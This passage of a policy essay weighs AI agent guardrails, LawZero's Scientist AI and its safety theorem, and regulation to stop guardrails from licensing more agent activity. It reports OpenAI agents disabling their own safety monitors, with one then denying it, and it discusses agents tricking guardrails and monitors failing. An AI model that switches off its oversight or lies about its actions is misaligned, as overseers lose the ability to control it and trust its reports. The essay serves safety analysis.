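Records can also be incomplete or misleading. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two such cases from October. In one, the agent also denied having removed its monitor. Mediafax adds that some alerts at OpenAI were rated less severe than they should have been. In some cases, the company had also wrongly concluded that an agent hadn't reached an outside service because the agent didn't get the information it wanted.

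People outside the company may not hear about blocked attempts. According to the essay on AI control, companies are likely to play them down with vague statements that their safety systems worked. Reporting standards may allow this. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* describes voluntary practices that US agencies published in October 2026. They define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. A company could argue that a blocked attempt doesn't count because it didn't compromise anything.

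Blocked attempts can together reveal as much as the accidents they replace, even if each one reveals less, because there can be many more of them. In the earlier example, the company goes from 100 small accidents a year to 30 accidents and 270 blocked attempts. Suppose each accident has a 1 percent chance of leading someone to discover the weakness behind the large loss. If blocked attempts never lead to that discovery, the yearly chance of making it falls from 63 to 26 percent. If each blocked attempt has a 0.25 percent chance of leading to it, the yearly chance is 62 percent.

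### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could estimate how informative blocked attempts are by counting how often companies respond to them with narrower permissions, a pause or a public report, and comparing that with responses to completed accidents of the same kind. To study reactions outside companies, they could give officials identical descriptions of what an agent tried to do, and randomly vary whether the officials are told that a guardrail stopped it. If officials were much less concerned when told the attempt was blocked, that would support the claim that warnings are lost when guardrails prevent accidents.

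*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a warning as convincing only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. Blocked attempts would probably fall far short of this standard, but so would most small accidents.

The argument also depends on which accidents guardrails prevent. In answering the long reply, the AI control essayist expects a smooth range of accidents, from minor to catastrophic, and thinks control mainly removes the small and medium-sized ones. The commenter expects few deadly accidents until AI has a plausible chance of taking over. If so, control would prevent few useful public warnings. Comparing incident counts by severity at similar organisations with and without guardrails could test this for ordinary agents. The dam comparison would gain support if guardrails made medium-sized accidents much rarer but did little to reduce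 the largest ones, though the largest may be too rare to count.

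## Strategies that build guardrails first

A guardrail-first strategy is a plan to reduce AI risk by building trustworthy supervisory AI before, or instead of, more capable agents. The best-developed example is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which his non-profit LawZero has been working on since June 2025. LawZero started with about $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In September 2026 it received another 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. The money will pay for more researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

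### How the Scientist AI would work

The core of the design is a predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, so they may pick up people's goals and dishonesty along with their knowledge. To prevent this, Bengio's team wants to label most training text only as a record that someone said something, and to label measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts.

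Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, gives the example of a job applicant who says "I agree with you". The applicant did say this, but may not agree. The predictor has to explain why the applicant said it, perhaps out of agreement or perhaps to get the job. It also has to estimate whether the claim is true, so users can later ask it about the facts and not just about what people would say.

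The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. If a forecast of a bank run helped to cause one, the training would not reward the predictor for being right. Separate code that people can inspect carries out any actions, such as searching the web.

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* compares the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), if the system releases an output with the log-odds if it does nothing. With a threshold of 1, it would block an output that raised the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, because the log-odds would rise by 1.1. It would also block one that raised the chance from 0.0001 to 0.0003 percent, but allow one that raised it from 20 to 30 percent, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.54. An operator would therefore need a much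 lower threshold where the background risk is high.

The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That may be false if an agent is halfway through moving a database, and Bengio's team accepts that such cases need a separate analysis.

### What the safety case proves

The main theorem in the July 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, using it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed limit over the whole deployment. The theorem states that

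probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The team groups all possible predictors by how well they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the limit is 100 percent, so the theorem gives no reassurance.

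Bengio's team expects R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a chatbot can cause severe mental-health harm to 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The team offers this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single false belief about what harms people could produce thousands of errors at once, which would make R far larger.

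The team argues that C should be small because nothing in consequence-invariant training should favour dangerous predictors. But nobody can currently calculate C or R. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

The team also assumes, but does not prove, that a guardrail with the best probabilities the data allow would keep the risk of the whole deployment within the limit. The argument also depends on a system for labelling the training data, which exists only as a list of requirements.

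The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor. It doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents built on top of the predictor. Leaving out those mistakes matters a lot for ordinary agents. Anthropic's classifier for auto mode most often failed by misjudging what the user had authorised, and a predictor with no hidden goals could make the same mistake. The proof therefore gives no miss rate, so we can't use it to calculate break-even growth.

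### From an alternative to agents to a basis for them

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues presented the Scientist AI both as an alternative to agents and as a guardrail for agents that people might build "despite the risks involved". They also wanted it to help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely. In a talk two months later, Bengio called non-agentic AI a possible building block for safe systems, "including agentic ones". When he launched LawZero that June, he wrote that he aimed to explore the design of safe agents "and not just their guardrail".

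By April 2026, when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he planned to build the guardrail first and then an agent, to meet the demand for agents. He also said that his presentations had focused too much on the non-agentic predictor. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirmed that the organisation was working on agentic extensions. This is mostly a change of emphasis, since safe agents were part of the plan almost from the start.

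To turn the predictor into an agent, developers would have it estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and then take an action with a high probability. The same model could serve as the guardrail. According to the interview summary, this would remove the risk that the agent learns to trick a separate guardrail. But the agent and the guardrail would also make the same mistakes. If the model wrongly predicted that a folder was unused, it could both propose deleting the folder and approve the deletion. An agent that searches thousands of actions for the best one is also especially likely to pick an action whose danger the model has underestimated.

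The different uses would affect total agency in different ways.

| Use of the Scientist AI | Likely effect on total agency | What could change the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses and experiments to scientists | Falls if it does work that agents would have done | Laboratories let agents run the experiments |
| Forecasting the dangers of a planned AI system | Falls if developers cancel the system | Developers ignore the forecast |
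| Checking agents that now run without a check | Falls slightly, as it blocks some actions | Users give the agents more access |
| Checking agents that firms would otherwise hold back | Rises, because the agents are new | Firms withdraw other agents |
| Working as an agent itself | Rises | It only replaces existing agents |

Commenters on the interview disagreed about how developers would respond to the Scientist AI's forecasts. One hoped that developers would ask it whether their plan to align a more powerful system would fail, and stop if it estimated an 88.5 percent chance of failure. Another expected a few careful developers to stop, many others not to ask, and some to go ahead anyway for fear that reckless developers would beat them.

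### Whether agents are coming anyway

The case for building guardrails first rests on four claims: people will build agents anyway, developers will adopt the guardrail, it will be more trustworthy than existing monitors, and it will prevent more harm than the extra agents cause.

In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks*, Goldman (2026) reports that Bengio called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". If he is right, withholding guardrails would mostly leave the same agents running with worse checks. Many companies already run agents despite their security concerns.

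But companies wouldn't necessarily release every agent anyway. Coding assistants would probably keep spreading without a Scientist AI, but OpenAI might release the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only if it had a better guardrail. People who treat agents as inevitable may also put less effort into stopping the most dangerous ones. One commenter on the interview thought the Scientist AI would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligent AI.

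Bengio still supports political action alongside the guardrail. In October 2026, he urged employees of frontier AI companies who care about safety to quit (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). The same month, he and Geoffrey Hinton joined a call for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Still, a guardrail that works well could make it harder to persuade governments to restrict agents.

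### Whether developers would adopt it

Bengio has said the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. Training a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would cost billions, according to the summary of the interview with Wiblin. LawZero's new government funding is much more than the roughly $35 million it had raised from donors by April 2026, but still far less than that training would cost. Even if LawZero raised enough money, the system might arrive after companies had given powerful agents a great deal of access.

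LawZero says it can reuse most of what companies already have, including their model architectures and training data. It plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, hoping the results will persuade others to pay for a large one. It also plans to retrain existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, to behave more like a Scientist AI. Retraining would be much quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantees, so the safety case doesn't cover the version most likely to be ready in time.

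Running the guardrail could be expensive too. If an agent costs 10 cents per action and an equally large guardrail costs 10 cents per check, checking every action doubles the cost. Checking only the riskiest fifth of actions adds 20 percent, but the operator needs a cheap and reliable way to identify those actions.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a sharper objection. If the Scientist AI is as capable as the untrusted agent and costs about as much to run, why use the agent? This could support the case for replacing agents with non-agentic AI. But a commenter on the interview expected agents to outcompete tools, as Gwern did, and imagined an army whose AI tells soldiers where to aim fighting one whose AI fires the guns. Competition may therefore keep agents in use alongside an equally intelligent predictor, at least until someone turns the predictor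 into an agent.

### Whether it would be more trustworthy than existing monitors

Bengio thinks today's monitors are either too weak to keep up with future agents or strong enough to be deceptive themselves. He compares the second kind to a dishonest prison guard. Predicting whether an action would cause harm requires knowledge but no goals, so a capable monitor doesn't have to be an agent.

Making a predictor honest removes only one source of failure. It can still be wrong about the facts, and it can't check anything after an agent has switched it off, as OpenAI's agents did to their monitors in two cases reported in October 2026. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) therefore treats the Scientist AI as one part of a system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

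One mathematical objection comes from *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones, if "dangerous" is a non-trivial property of what the programs do. No guardrail can therefore be perfect on every possible program, but the proof still allows one that misses 2 percent of harmful actions and blocks 1 percent of harmless ones, which could be a great improvement.

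*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to an AI more powerful than itself. The proof doesn't cover a guardrail as capable as the agent, but that capability makes it expensive.

Predictions can also change what they predict, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out. For example, announcing that a shop will run out of bread may lead people to buy it all. Bengio's team wants the predictor to account for the effect of releasing a prediction. If several predictions would each come true once released, separate code with published criteria would choose between them, for instance by picking the safest. The goals would then be visible in the code, although somebody would still have to choose good ones.

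For some harms, a simpler guardrail may be more trustworthy. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends symbolic guardrails, which enforce fixed rules, as a practical way to give cautious companies the guarantees they need. For example, a rule that stops an agent from paying more than $500 without approval doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But nobody can write such a rule for "do no harm", so a predictor would be most useful for harms that fixed rules can't cover.

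Researchers could help test whether a Scientist AI is a better guardrail than an ordinary AI monitor or a set of fixed rules by having all three check the same agent runs, including runs with ambiguous requests and honest mistakes. They would measure how often each one misses harm at the same false-alarm rate. Until someone does this, the claim that the Scientist AI would be better rests mostly on theory.

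### Whether it would prevent more harm than it adds

Bengio says that technical safety is not sufficient. In the interview, he said that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than people losing control of AI by accident, partly because he now sees a way to avoid the accident. A perfectly honest predictor could help such a group, and anyone who wanted dangerous agents could remove the guardrail.

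Break-even growth depends heavily on the share of harm that the guardrail covers. Suppose it covers harm from agents' own errors and goals but not from human misuse, and misses 10 percent of the harm it covers. If agents' errors and goals cause 60 percent of all expected harm, and misuse causes the rest, break-even growth is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or about 2.2. If they cause only 30 percent, it falls to about 1.4. The larger the share of harm from human misuse, the less extra agent activity it takes to cancel the guardrail's benefit.

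To deal with misuse, Bengio wants a treaty in which countries agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits. None of these terms limits the number of agents or their permissions, so countries could keep all three promises while total agency grew enormously. Someone who cares more about harm than agency might accept this if the countries kept their promises.

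The claims also partly conflict. If companies would run their agents anyway, a guardrail adds little agent activity and probably reduces harm. But developers have the strongest reason to adopt a guardrail when it lets them sell agents that customers would otherwise reject, and then it adds a lot of activity. So supporters can't assume, for the same agent, that a guardrail will add little activity and that developers will have their strongest reason to adopt it. Their case is strongest for agents already in use with poor checks, and weakest for agents that companies are holding back because they can't control them.

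### Keeping a guardrail from becoming a licence

People may treat installing a guardrail as enough reason to give an agent more access or less supervision. Governments could prevent this by requiring guardrails for agents already in use and deciding separately whether to allow riskier agents. An insurer or a large customer could require the same in a contract. The EU's AI Act will require that people can oversee high-risk AI systems once those duties take effect, but it does not require an automated check on each action. The White House accord on internal controls and audits is voluntary.

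Such a requirement could become a formality. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to prove that an agent's guardrail ran. The proof doesn't show that the guardrail made the right decision. The method also requires the guardrail's code to be public, which helps a dishonest developer find ways around it. A financial news agent could provide a valid proof and still give false advice. Regulators would therefore need to measure the guardrail's miss rate on the tasks the agent will do.

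Limits on scale or permissions directly restrict growth. Suppose a guardrail replaces habitual human approval and break-even growth is 4, as in the earlier example. If a regulator bars the company from more than doubling its agents' activity before the next audit, harm falls by at least half, as long as the mix of tasks and the permissions stay the same. A cap on activity is better here than a cap on risk, because a developer under a risk cap can use every safety gain to expand.

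The guardrail itself could enforce a limit on the total risk of a deployment. Bengio's team suggests dividing that limit among the individual outputs. If the limit were 1 percent a month, a company could run about 1,000 actions with a risk of 0.001 percent each. To run 10,000, it would have to keep the average risk to 0.0001 percent, so the checks would automatically get stricter as the number of actions grew.

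Companies already set some limits of this kind on their own, as OpenAI did when it restored only limited internal access to its paused model. The White House accord sets no limit on the pace of development. A legal cap could fail if companies divided their agents among several subsidiaries, or if regulators raised it after a quiet year even though a rare disaster could still happen.

Another condition is that whoever deploys an agent stays liable for the harm it causes, even if a certified guardrail approved the action. Legislators or courts could impose this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. But it mainly makes manufacturers liable for defective products, so a company that only uses an agent may not be liable under it. Contracts could also weaken the rule. If the guardrail's maker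 promised to cover a customer's losses, the customer would have little reason to limit its agents. Liability also doesn't address harm that victims can't trace to an agent.

LawZero could also license its guardrail on terms that forbid customers from widening an agent's permissions without new tests and require them to report what the guardrail misses. It could withdraw the licence from customers who refused. Goldman reports that LawZero's board is meant to help decide whom to work with, how to share the research and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination". But strict terms would reduce adoption, and a company that disliked them could use another guardrail or build its own from the published papers.

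Public counts of agent activity would make all of these conditions easier to enforce. Governments could require developers to publish how many actions their agents take, how many a person reviews and how many can change something outside the developer's systems. The open letter that Nichols covers calls for companies to disclose AI breaches, but these counts are needed too.

Suppose reported breaches fall from 40 to 30 in a year. If agents took three times as many actions that year, breaches per action fell by 75 percent, so the safeguards or the agents probably improved. If agents took half as many, breaches per action rose by 50 percent, and the total fell only because people used agents less. Companies could still distort the counts, for example by recording a long series of commands as one action. Regulators would need a common definition of an action and access to the logs.

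### The case for not building the most autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues divide AI systems into five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. They accept semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, but would rule out fully autonomous ones, which can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.

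Their main reason is that such an agent can act outside the guardrails people design for it. They also examined 14 values, such as privacy, security and truthfulness, and found no clear benefit in full autonomy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues use the case to argue for human control, but it also supports Bengio's idea of an independent second system.

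The two strategies are compatible for many agents. A company could use a semi-autonomous agent, keep people in charge of important decisions and have a guardrail check the rest. Mitchell and colleagues call for new ways to verify that agents stay within their limits, and a guardrail could help with that verification.

The guardrail-first strategy conflicts with the proposal of Mitchell and colleagues when a company wants an agent to write and run code on live systems overnight, unsupervised. The company could follow the guardrail-first strategy and allow each action whose estimated risk is low enough, and a better guardrail would let the agent do more work. Mitchell and colleagues propose that nobody should build the agent if it can act beyond predefined constraints, however low the estimated risk.

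The scope of the ban on fully autonomous agents depends on whether a guardrail counts as a predefined constraint. If it does, adding one could make a fully autonomous agent semi-autonomous, and the ban would cover very little. If only a person's ability to intervene counts, the ban might cover a coding agent that works unattended, however good its guardrail is. This stricter version would be hard to enforce, since an ordinary agent may need only command-line access to write and run code.

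The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit also looks weaker than it did in early 2025. Engineers at Nuro now leave coding agents to work through the night, presumably because it is useful. That strengthens the case for banning unattended agents only where a mistake could kill people or do irreversible damage, and requiring guardrails elsewhere. Bengio's strategy has no such fixed boundary, so developers could keep extending what agents do without supervision unless lawmakers set one that doesn't move whenever guardrails improve.
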